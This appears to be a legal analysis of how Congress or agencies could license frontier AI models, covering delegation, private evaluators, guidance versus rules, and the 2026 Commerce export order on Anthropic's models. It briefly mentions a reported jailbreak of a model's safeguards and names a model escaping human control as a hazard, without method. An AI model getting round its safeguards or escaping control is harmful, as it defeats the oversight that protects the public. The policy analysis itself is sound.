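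A court would probably still uphold the law, because judges read a phrase together with the statute's purposes, definitions and other provisions. But if those were just as vague as the phrase itself, a developer would have a better argument than Allstates did. Congress could easily reduce that risk when it drafts the law.

Naming the hazard in the statute would probably help most. Congress could define the risk as mass deaths from biological or chemical weapons, severe damage to critical infrastructure, or a model escaping human control. A judge could then tell that a condition meant to protect newspaper jobs was outside the agency's power. Congress might leave out a danger nobody has thought of yet, so it could also add "harms of comparable severity", which a court would interpret in light of the named examples.

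Congress could also list factors for the agency to weigh, such as the severity and likelihood of the harm, how much the model adds to what people can already do, and the cost of a safeguard. The list would guide the agency less if the agency only had to "consider" each factor and could then reach any result it liked. Congress can prevent this by ranking the factors. For example, it could require every feasible safeguard against mass-casualty harms but let the agency balance costs and benefits for lesser harms.

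A threshold based on training compute or a test result would make clear which developers need a license but not what the agency may demand of them, so it would remove only part of the vagueness. Under *Whitman*, Congress does not need to quantify the acceptable risk.

Requiring a finding may work better than setting a number. Before imposing a condition, the agency would have to find that a model materially increases the chance of a listed harm and that the condition would reduce that chance. A court could check the finding against the evidence. The requirement would also partly answer Nalbandian's objection, because a fact would trigger the agency's power. The agency could still change its tests as models improve.

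### When a private body may help

An agency may not have enough people who can test frontier models, so Congress might use third-party evaluators. The Constitution allows private bodies to help agencies as long as government officials keep control. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices. A federal commission could approve, reject or change the proposals, so the commission decided the prices.

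Four years earlier, in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court had struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The usual count of two successful nondelegation challenges omits this case. The Court particularly objected to giving this power to private parties whose interests could conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. A small AI developer could make the same objection if a body run by its largest competitors wrote binding license standards.

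*Consumers' Research* is the most recent Supreme Court decision on delegation to private bodies. The FCC uses a private nonprofit company to run the subsidy fund and estimate how much money it will need. The Court found no unlawful delegation because the company must follow the FCC's rules, anyone harmed by its actions can ask the FCC for a fresh decision, and the FCC has the final say on the budget. Justice Jackson joined the majority but questioned whether the Constitution supports a separate doctrine for delegation to private bodies.

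In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that agencies may not delegate decisions to outside parties unless Congress has authorized it, though they may use outsiders to collect facts or give advice. An AI agency could therefore probably use its ordinary powers to hire a laboratory to run tests, but it would need clearer authority to let the laboratory decide who gets a license.

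### The horse-racing cases

The most detailed recent dispute over private regulators concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit, a central role in writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority.

In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute and could not rewrite the Authority's rules if it preferred a different policy. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since accepted the rulemaking system, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

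The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, issue subpoenas, carry out searches and impose fines. An FTC judge and then the FTC itself can review a penalty afresh. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld this system for a second time, reasoning that the FTC can write rules in advance to control the Authority's investigations and hearings. The court left open challenges to how the system works in particular cases.

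The Fifth Circuit disagreed on June 11, 2026, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider an earlier ruling in light of *Consumers' Research*. It held that reviewing a penalty afterward does not give the FTC control over the search or prosecution that led to it. The court thought the government supervises the securities industry's similar private regulator much more closely. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce the rules itself, remove the regulator's directors and cancel its registration.

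The government wants the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) asked the Court in August to review the Fifth Circuit's decision and defer action on a petition from Oklahoma and others challenging the Sixth Circuit's decision. The petitions were pending at the end of the month. The Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, so the Authority could keep working in most of the region.

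Sauer and colleagues defend the system with the example of a rule limiting how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the Authority finds a violation on a video of the race, the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own conclusion, so in their view the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. This argument is persuasive for a simple penalty based on a recording, but weaker for a search, which the FTC cannot undo afterward.

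### What an AI evaluator could safely do

Testing a model and reporting the results to the agency is the safest role. The agency would decide whether the results justify a license, and it could rerun the tests or read the records, much as the FTC can rewatch a race. It would need access to the model and some expert staff to do this. An agency that approved every report without reading it would keep its legal power to decide, but a developer might still challenge a refusal by arguing that no official had really made the decision.

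A law that barred the agency from granting a license without an evaluator's certificate would be riskier, because it would give the evaluator a veto. Congress could fix this by letting the developer appeal to the agency, which would look at the evidence afresh. The appeal would also have to be quick. If a failed test blocked a release immediately and the agency took six months to review it, the developer could lose much of the model's commercial value before any official considered the case. It would be safer to give a failed test no legal effect until the agency acts on it.

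Evaluators may also need to see internal documents or inspect a developer's servers. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the agency should order and limit that access itself, instead of giving a private firm its own power to search. The Sixth Circuit might accept agency rules that controlled the firm's searches. Until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, Congress would be wise to draft a statute that meets the Fifth Circuit's stricter standard.

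A private body can also draft technical standards, provided the agency reviews them and can reject or change them. But if a license required compliance with a private testing standard "as revised from time to time", the private body could change the developer's duties without any official's approval. To avoid this, the agency could adopt a dated edition and review each revision before it became binding.

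The way a powerful private body's leaders are appointed may raise a separate constitutional problem. The Appointments Clause governs how federal officers are chosen, and a racing company has asked the Supreme Court to apply it to the horse-racing Authority. In September, Supreme Court Report, a website that forecasts which cases the Court will take, gave the petition a 28% chance of being taken, against about 4% for a typical paid case. Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the Authority's directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers because Congress gave them government power. This argument probably wouldn't threaten an evaluator hired to run tests, but a permanent private institute with power to grant or refuse AI licenses would be an obvious target.

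## When an interpretation becomes a new rule

Suppose the agency in the earlier example does have the power to require outside audits, and it announces on its website, without notice and comment, that "reasonable measures" include an outside audit. Even if audits are sensible, the announcement is valid only if it is an interpretive rule rather than a legislative one.

### What § 553 requires and exempts

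The notice-and-comment requirement comes from 5 U.S.C. § 553. The section, as reproduced by the National Archives, also requires the agency to state the legal authority for its proposal, include a "concise general statement" of basis and purpose in the final rule, and normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

Several kinds of rules escape some or all of this:

- interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and rules about an agency's own organization or procedure need no notice and comment;
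- an agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause", if it finds the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest and gives its reasons in the rule;
- the whole section does not apply so far as a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, or matters such as federal grants and contracts.

An agency issues a policy statement to tell the public how it plans to use a discretionary power. An AI agency might announce, for example, that it will inspect the developers of the largest models first. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that a policy statement cannot impose new obligations and, more controversially, must leave officials free to depart from it. If a court finds that officials lack this freedom, it treats the statement as a legislative rule that the agency adopted unlawfully.

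The Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Missouri* that the health secretary had good cause to issue his vaccination requirement without first taking comments. He had found that acting before the winter flu season would significantly reduce infections and deaths. An AI agency might have as good a reason if tests showed that a model due for release next week could help someone make a pathogen. A general statement that AI develops quickly would be a much weaker reason, since the agency could give it for every rule.

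The military and foreign affairs exception covers government functions, so the obvious military uses of frontier models are not enough to trigger it. Deciding whether a company may sell a chatbot to American customers does not become a military function merely because the military also uses it. Classified testing by the National Security Agency is more likely to qualify. ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, recommended narrowing the exception to matters that an executive order requires officials to keep secret, but Congress had not changed the broad wording in the U.S. Code as of November 2026. Commerce does not need the exception for its export controls, because the export-control statute has its own exemption from § 553.

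### Four signs of a legislative rule

Most disputes are about interpretive rules, because agencies can describe almost any new requirement as an explanation of an old one. The leading test comes from *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration (1993)*, where the D.C. Circuit complained that earlier courts had left the distinction between interpretive and legislative rules "enshrouded in considerable smog".

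Mine operators had to report within ten days whenever a miner was "diagnosed" with certain lung diseases. When operators asked whether an x-ray could count as a diagnosis, the mine safety agency answered in a series of letters that it could if the miner had been exposed to harmful dust and the x-ray scored 1/0 or higher on a 12-step international scale. An operator who doubted a score could have more expert readers check it. The agency took no comments on the letters, and the industry sued.

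The court held that the letters were interpretive. According to Wikipedia's *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration*, a rule is legislative under the court's test if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Without the rule, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcement?
- Did the agency publish the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations?
- Did the agency explicitly invoke its general power to make legislative rules?
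- Does the rule effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

Later courts have given little weight to publication. The mining letters counted as interpretations because operators already had a duty to report diagnoses, and the letters only defined the term. An interpretation may draw "crisper and more detailed lines" than the text it interprets, since it would otherwise be of little use.

For AI, the answer to the first question depends on how Congress writes the duty. If the statute says that developers must take reasonable measures, the agency could bring a case against a careless developer without making any rule, so the audit announcement might count as an interpretation. If the statute says that developers must follow whatever safety standards the agency sets, they have no duty until it sets them, so the announcement would be a legislative rule.

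### The eight-foot fence

Patrick Hoctor raised lions, tigers and their hybrids on a farm in Indiana. A federal regulation required animal housing to be "structurally sound" and strong enough to contain the animals. Hoctor kept his animals in pens, put a fence around the pens and, on the advice of a government veterinarian, built a six-foot fence around the whole compound. A year later, the Department of Agriculture told its inspectors in an internal memorandum that dangerous animals must be behind an outer fence at least eight feet high. Inspectors repeatedly cited Hoctor because his outer fence was two feet too low.

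In *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), the department argued that its eight-foot fence requirement was an interpretation of the regulation on structural soundness. Its lawyer suggested that a six-foot fence has no structural strength between six feet and eight. The Seventh Circuit threw out the sanction. Chief Judge Posner assumed for the sake of argument that the regulation imposed a general duty to keep the animals in, and that the department had the power to require eight-foot fences. But the department could not derive eight feet by interpreting that duty, because seven and a half or nine would serve it about as well. An agency that picks one number from a range of reasonable ones is doing what legislatures do, so it has to hear from the people the choice affects. Here they included thousands of animal dealers, some of whom would have had to tear down good fences.

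Posner allowed for two kinds of exceptions. In technical fields, an agency may be able to translate a general duty into a number by using criteria that experts already accept, as the mine safety agency did with x-rays. An agency can also use a number as a rule of thumb. The department would have had a stronger case if it had presumed that a fence under eight feet was insecure and let dealers prove otherwise. Its lawyer hinted in court that a moat or an electric fence might have been enough, but the memorandum did not allow alternatives, and the lawyer could not change the rule during argument.

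Another part of the opinion matters more since *Loper Bright*. Posner wrote that when Congress authorizes an agency to create standards, it delegates legislative power and leaves the agency nothing to interpret, so any binding standard the agency makes is legislative. The stronger an AI agency's argument that Congress delegated the choice of "reasonable measures" to it, the harder it is to call the audit requirement an interpretation. If the agency says it was only interpreting the statute, it can skip notice and comment, but the judge will then decide independently what "reasonable measures" means and give the agency's view *Skidmore* respect at most.

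### Deriving a number for AI models

Suppose the agency's website says that any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations needs an outside audit. This threshold is very much like the fence requirement in *Hoctor*. Training compute is easy to check and has some connection to danger, but nothing in the phrase "reasonable measures against catastrophic risk" implies 10²⁶ rather than half or twice that number. A developer just over the threshold would face a large cost that a rival just under it would avoid. A court that followed *Hoctor* would almost certainly require notice and comment.

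A test score could be easier to defend if it were based on a measurement. If the agency barred the release of any model that scored above 60% on a test of laboratory skills in virology, a developer would ask why the cutoff wasn't 55% or 70%. The agency would have a better answer if the statute referred to models that match human experts, and specialists averaged 60% on the same test. But AI researchers have no scale for dangerous abilities as settled as the x-ray scale, which doctors were already using when the mine safety agency adopted it. If the agency designed its own test, it would be choosing the questions as well as the cutoff.

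The safest way to use a numerical threshold without notice and comment is as a presumption. The agency could say that it expects a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to need an outside audit, but that a developer may show that other measures protect the public equally well. The agency would have to be genuinely open to such showings. If every developer that tried to rebut the presumption failed, it would start to look like a flat rule.

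### Guidance that binds in practice

Courts also look at how an agency uses a document. In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed 19 pages of guidance on permits for sources of air pollution. States issue these permits, but the EPA can block one by objecting within 45 days. A 1992 regulation told states to add "periodic monitoring" to a permit if the underlying emission standard had no regular testing. In 1998 two EPA officials issued guidance telling states to also review standards that did have regular testing, and to demand more where it seemed inadequate. Companies reported that state officials following the guidance were insisting on continuous monitors instead of trained observers who watched the smoke.

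The EPA argued that the guidance was not binding, citing a closing paragraph that said so. The court called that paragraph boilerplate, because the agency had ended every guidance document with it since 1991. The court said of the rest that it "commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates". The judges held that guidance is binding for practical purposes if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply. They also found that this guidance had in effect amended the 1992 regulation. One smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so moving a company from yearly to monthly tests was a substantive change.

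The same court applied similar reasoning to guidance on a website in *National Council for Adoption v. Antony J. Blinken* (2021). In 2018 the State Department said in an FAQ answer about fees that "soft referrals" were not acceptable. Many adoption agencies had never heard the phrase. On two other web pages, the department explained that it covered certain ways of matching a child with parents before officials had finished their checks. The department said it was clarifying rules from 2006. The court responded that the department had never announced a categorical ban on these practices, and that an adoption agency could lose its accreditation for ignoring the guidance. It held that the guidance was a legislative rule and vacated it.

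An AI licensing agency would constantly risk turning its guidance into a new rule. Developers waiting for approval already have reason to follow the guidance, and the staff reviewing their applications will find it easiest to check them against it line by line. The agency could reduce this risk by approving some applications that departed from the guidance and publishing its reasons. A disclaimer that the guidance isn't binding would not help much.

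Still, pressure to comply cannot be the whole test. Mine operators also faced penalties for failing to report, yet the letters about x-rays were interpretive. An agency that believes a statute requires something will say so in mandatory terms. The practical test therefore works better for policy statements, which are supposed to leave the outcome open, than for interpretations. For interpretations, the more useful part of *Appalachian Power* is its comparison of the guidance with the text the agency claimed to be explaining.

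### Changing an interpretation

An AI agency will often want to revise its guidance, and the D.C. Circuit used to make this difficult. Under a doctrine the court adopted in 1997, an agency that had given its regulation a definitive interpretation could not significantly change that interpretation without notice and comment.

The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Labor Department had said in 2006 that typical mortgage-loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 that they were, without taking comments either time. The Court ruled unanimously for the department. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive rules from notice and comment and requires the same procedure for changing a rule as for making it, and courts may not require more procedure than the Act does.

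The AI agency could therefore announce in March that in-house testing is enough and in September that it is not. But *Mortgage Bankers* does not settle how to tell whether a statement is interpretive, which is the main difficulty. The parties had litigated the case on the understanding that the department's statement was interpretive, and the Court declined to provide a test. *Appalachian Power* relied partly on the doctrine that the Supreme Court rejected, so it is weaker support for complaints that an agency merely changed its interpretation. Its holding that guidance may not amend a regulation does not depend on that doctrine.

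An agency that changes its interpretation must also show that it knows it is doing so, give good reasons and take account of serious reliance on the old interpretation. A developer that spent a year building an in-house testing team, for example, could fairly ask why the agency accepted in-house testing in March but no longer does.

### Deference to an agency's reading of its own rules

Suppose the agency does use notice and comment to adopt a regulation requiring an "adequate evaluation" before release. It later says that an evaluation is adequate only if testers switch off the model's safeguards. The agency is now interpreting its own regulation, whereas *Loper Bright* was about interpreting statutes.

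*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) governs when courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated, and the result depended on what "relevant" records meant in a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. The Supreme Court kept this deference but restricted it. A judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation, and may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment, so a reading invented for a lawsuit or one that surprises companies does not qualify. The Agriculture Department relied on a much looser standard in *Hoctor*, under which an agency's reading controlled unless it was plainly wrong.

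The agency might well meet these conditions when it interprets "adequate" safeguards, since the question is technical and the word is vague. But it could not get deference by copying "reasonable measures" from the statute into a regulation and then interpreting the copy. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Gonzales v. Oregon* because such a dispute is really about what the statute means.

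*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, and the *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* lists no decision that did among the major recent developments, so *Kisor* still binds lower courts. It may not last, though, because the sentence in § 706 on which *Loper Bright* relied also requires courts to determine the meaning of "the terms of an agency action", which would seem to include regulations. Anyone drafting a licensing rule today would be wise to write the important details into the regulation instead of counting on deference later.

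### Deciding one license at a time

An agency can avoid § 553 by making policy as it decides individual applications. The Supreme Court allowed this in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), known as *Chenery II*. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize the company. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders, although no rule or earlier decision had forbidden the purchases. The Court upheld the SEC's order. It reasoned that some problems are impossible to foresee, some are too new to settle in a general rule, and others vary too much from case to case. The choice between rules and individual orders is therefore mainly the agency's. If a new principle is unfair to people who acted before the agency announced it,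 a court must weigh that unfairness against the harm of a result that defeats the statute's purpose.

A recent decision about flavored e-cigarettes is closer to AI licensing. A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product, and the FDA must refuse unless the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products. The FDA had proposed a rule on what applications must contain but had not finished it when it began turning companies down in 2021. It told many of them that they lacked sufficiently rigorous studies showing that dessert and fruit flavors had benefits over tobacco flavor.

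In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that the FDA had unlawfully changed its requirements after publishing guidance on them. Justice Alito repeated the principle from *Chenery II* that an agency may generally develop its standards through rules or individual decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) calls this argument unremarkable but calls its endorsement by all nine justices important. An AI agency with a similarly broad standard could work out in its first few decisions whether developers need outside audits, and write the answer into each license.

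The FDA admitted one misstep. It had told manufacturers that their plans for keeping products away from minors would be "critical", then decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate them. It argued that the plans would have made no difference, and the Supreme Court sent that issue back to the lower court. An AI agency that asks every developer for a detailed safety plan should probably evaluate each plan, even if it expects to refuse the license for another reason.

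### Protections for license holders

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act protects companies that apply for a license or already have one. An agency must decide an application within a reasonable time. Before it starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a license, it must tell the holder in writing what conduct may justify this, and give the holder a chance to comply. If a company applies in time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the old license stays in force until the agency decides. (The neighboring § 558(b), under which Anthropic won a ruling, bars agencies from imposing sanctions that the law does not authorize.)

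The second chance has exceptions for willful violations and for cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An AI agency would be tempted to rely on the latter every time, since safety is the reason for the license. A judge would probably want to know why the model could not stay available for the few days it takes to send a letter. The agency should have no trouble answering if the model was actively helping people break into hospital networks, but it would have trouble if the violation was a late audit report.

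The section also lists withdrawal, suspension, revocation and annulment but not amendment, although the act's definition of "licensing" includes amending a license. The agency could therefore argue that it may add an audit condition partway through a license without offering the second chance. The argument seems sound for an ordinary condition but weak for one so strict that the developer would have to shut the model down, because such a condition would in effect suspend the license.

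### Fair notice before a penalty

Fining a company for breaking a requirement it could not have known about is different from refusing it a license for reasons it did not expect. The EPA fined General Electric $25,000 for distilling a solvent contaminated with toxic chemicals before disposing of it. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of its regulations but canceled the fine, because a company acting in good faith could not have worked out from the regulations, or from anything else the agency had said, that this step was forbidden.

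A developer could therefore lose the argument about what "reasonable measures" means and still owe nothing for its past conduct. Developers will find it harder to claim surprise if the agency has published guidance on how it reads the law, even if that guidance isn't binding. The agency can also announce a new reading in one case and penalize only later conduct. Capozzi (2026), in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, notes that the Supreme Court called the Federal Communications Commission wise for doing this when it took a stricter view of indecent language on television.

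It may also matter whether an agency or a court imposes the fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) (included in Hickman, Pierce and Walker, *Summer 2024 Update Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials*, 2024), the Supreme Court held that a fund manager whom the SEC had fined for fraud was entitled to a jury trial, because the SEC's claim closely resembled an old common-law one. The Court distinguished an earlier case about OSHA, whose rules resembled "a detailed building code" and did not come from the common law. A fine for failing to take reasonable measures is arguably more like the fraud case, because the duty closely resembles negligence. The comparison is imperfect, since negligence requires an injury and the agency would want to act before one. But it gives an agency that hopes to impose fines without going to court another reason to adopt specific rules. *Jarkesy* was about money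 penalties, so it is a much weaker objection to revoking a license.

### When identical conditions become a rule

If the agency has licensed ten developers and all ten licenses require the same outside audit in the same words, an eleventh developer could claim that the agency has made a rule without saying so.

The Supreme Court has not resolved when an interpretation becomes a new rule. In the e-cigarette case, the lower court had suggested in a footnote that the FDA imposed a "de facto ban" on flavors by refusing applications en masse, without the notice and comment that the tobacco statute required. The first wave of refusals covered about 320 applicants and 1.2 million products. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether the FDA should have made a rule first, because it had not agreed to hear that question and the parties had barely briefed it.

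Repeating an interpretation across cases is weak evidence by itself that an agency has made a new rule. Similar applicants should get similar treatment, and the National Labor Relations Board has made almost all its policy through individual cases. But in a 1966 case, the Board announced that employers must give unions a list of workers' names and addresses before an election, and it applied this requirement only to future elections, not to the companies in that case. When the requirement reached the Supreme Court in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), six justices thought the Board had improperly made a rule. The employer still lost because the Board had also ordered it directly to hand over the list.

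The eleventh developer's best evidence would be an internal memorandum telling staff to put the audit condition in every license. That would be close to *Appalachian Power*, where state officials wrote permit conditions from federal guidance. It would also help the developer if the agency had used the same words for very different models, or had answered objections by saying that audits were its policy. The agency may follow its earlier decisions but must be ready to defend them, so it would be in a much better position if each decision explained why that developer's own tests were not enough, and if the eleventh developer could reopen the whole issue with new evidence.

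Developers based in California can also cite *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Trade Commission should have made a rule instead of using a case against one Oregon car dealer to change the law on repossessed cars nationwide. Later panels have read the decision narrowly, so it is useful only as a supplement to evidence about how the agency decides.

### Speed and participation

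There is a strong case for letting agencies interpret freely in a field where a model can be out of date within months. Posner thought an agency would be "stymied" if it had to stop for notice and comment, possibly for several years, whenever it enforced a statute on a new theory. He added that an agency does the public a favor by announcing its view before enforcing it. If courts make announcements too risky, officials may not reveal their views until they next refuse a license, which would give developers less warning than bad guidance would have.

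Capozzi, Missouri's solicitor general, argues that rulemaking gives everyone fair notice and makes the agency consider a wide range of views. In an individual case, the agency hears only one party's arguments and may base a general policy on that party's unusual facts. This seems a serious worry for AI because the first applicants would probably be the largest developers, which can easily afford an outside audit and might not mind if smaller rivals could not. Smaller rivals, academic researchers and people who publish open models would have no say in whether the agency required an audit, though the next license might well contain the same requirement.

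The procedure can also be faster than the FDA's experience suggests. The FDA declared in 2016 that e-cigarettes needed its permission, but it proposed a rule on applications only in 2019 and finished it in October 2021, weeks after it began refusing applications. Comments account for only part of that delay. An AI agency could propose its testing rule before the first application arrived. The rule could also include a method for updating a threshold, such as retesting human experts every year, so that the agency would not have to repeat the procedure each time the threshold changed.

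## Existing statutes used or proposed as licensing powers over frontier models

Congress has not given any agency the power to license frontier models, so officials who want that power have to look for it in statutes written for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a license requirement on Anthropic. The requirement lasted less than three weeks, and no court ruled on it. It is the clearest example so far of an agency using general statutory language to require a license for a frontier model.

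### The June 12 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It built Fable on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity model reserved for selected users, and added safeguards against misuse for hacking. An Amazon researcher then reported a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

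On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to get a license before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The British government's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing them.

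The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a stated transaction now needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce sends these letters fairly often to chip companies about particular customers in China, and that a public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign customer.

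### The two provisions

Commerce cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under § 4817, an interagency process first identifies emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The process must include a notice and comment period and consider how export controls would affect the technologies' domestic development. Commerce then controls the technologies identified. It may begin with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

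Those last words describe an "is informed" letter almost exactly. But the power covers only technology that the interagency process has identified. Jeffrey Kessler of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged to Congress that other agencies did not review the letter. If no earlier interagency process had identified frontier models either, Commerce skipped a step that its power depends on.

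Commerce also cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). As published in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the regulation lets the bureau require a license for "specific exports" that pose an "unacceptable risk" of reaching military intelligence in certain countries. These are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a group that includes Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews all applications under a presumption of denial.

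"Unacceptable risk" is as open-ended as any phrase in the AI bills, but this regulation limits it to one kind of harm. Commerce therefore had less freedom than an agency would have under a statute that used the phrase without specifying the kind of harm.

### Is a model "technology"?

Export regulations cover commodities, software and technology. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Defense Department's export-control office, reproduces the definition of technology as information "necessary for" developing, producing, using or maintaining an item. A note lists "models" among the forms technology can take, along with blueprints and diagrams. Mayer Brown notes that the word "models" has been in the definition since at least 1996, so it gives Commerce little support for regulating AI models.

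The best candidate is a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the weights fit most cleanly because they are the technology itself. Commerce therefore had a fairly strong legal basis for requiring a license before Anthropic's foreign employees could handle the weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive them.

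Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology. For example, instructions for breaking into a network might be information necessary for using hacking tools that the regulations already control. This theory could cover dangerous answers but not answers that help with a legal brief. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers. Commerce also did not name the controlled items that the models would help someone develop or use.

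Commerce could also have called the models software. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the regulations, which under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* means nearly everything in the United States, even if it is not on the control list. The exception for published software probably would not cover Fable, because Anthropic let the public use the model without giving anyone a copy.

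Calling the models software would have created a different problem. The regulations treat giving technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export", but BIS's *Export* expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. If a court had found weights closer to object code than to source code, Commerce could have stopped Anthropic from sending Mythos abroad but not from giving it to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

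### Is remote use a "release"?

A deemed export requires a "release" to a foreign person, which BIS's *Release* defines as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of it. Someone using Anthropic's Fable types a request and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The model also stays on its servers when the user is abroad, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has sent it out of the country.

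BIS had taken much the same view of cloud computing for years. BIS (2009) advised a company that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the regulations, because the seller sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. The seller did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In its next opinion, BIS found that cloud providers did not need deemed-export licenses for foreign staff who maintained their systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS added that software is not exported when foreign customers use it online without downloading it.

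Commerce could answer that those opinions concerned different services. The 2009 opinion said that different facts might lead to different obligations, and the seller in that case could not see which programs its customers ran. The 2014 opinion also said that "there may be export of technology in this context". Unlike a payroll program, a model that explains how to attack a power grid may transmit technology.

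Another possible argument concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay replies that programmers can also work backward from object code to source code, yet the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. BIS stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Because distillation takes so many questions, the risk would better support limiting how much each customer may use the model than banning any use at all.

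A court would probably not defer to Commerce's reading of "release." The term appears in the department's own regulation, so *Kisor* would apply, and a court would defer only if the reading reflected the agency's considered judgment and did not take companies by surprise. Commerce wrote the letter within three days of Fable's launch, and the letter departed from opinions that BIS still had on its website.

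Commerce had a better legal basis for restricting some customers. Section 744.6 of the regulations covers services as well as exports, and the 2009 opinion warned that it could apply to cloud computing if the provider knew that its service would help someone build certain weapons. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the controls on Americans' activities to some military-intelligence uses. Commerce could therefore have told Anthropic not to serve users connected with Chinese military intelligence, without having to show a release, but it almost certainly could not have used the same provision to exclude everyone in Canada.

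### Does the end-use rule cover every foreign national?

Section 744.22 defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. The end use must involve military items on specified control lists. A Canadian programmer working on legal software clearly falls outside both definitions.

Commerce's best answer is the risk of diversion. In the letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Requiring a license for an innocent buyer in France can make sense if the buyer might pass the item on. With an online service, a user in Beijing can also pretend to be in France.

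The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the same facts to argue against the order. Users can easily fake their location, and an American could forward the model's answers to anyone, so a nationality rule would not prevent all diversion however broadly Commerce wrote it. The regulation's text is also a problem, because if the risk of diversion can justify requiring a license for every foreigner in the world, the list of countries has almost no effect and "specific exports" means any export. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for such a broad requirement on these grounds.

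Section 4817 gives Commerce a better argument because the power it grants is not limited to particular countries. But when Commerce decides how strictly to control a technology, it must consider existing lists of restricted countries and the technology's likely uses and users. A rule that imposes the same controls on exports to Canada and North Korea is difficult to reconcile with that requirement, at least without an explanation.

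### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a need for the bill because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American software online. Mayer Brown also treats the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power.

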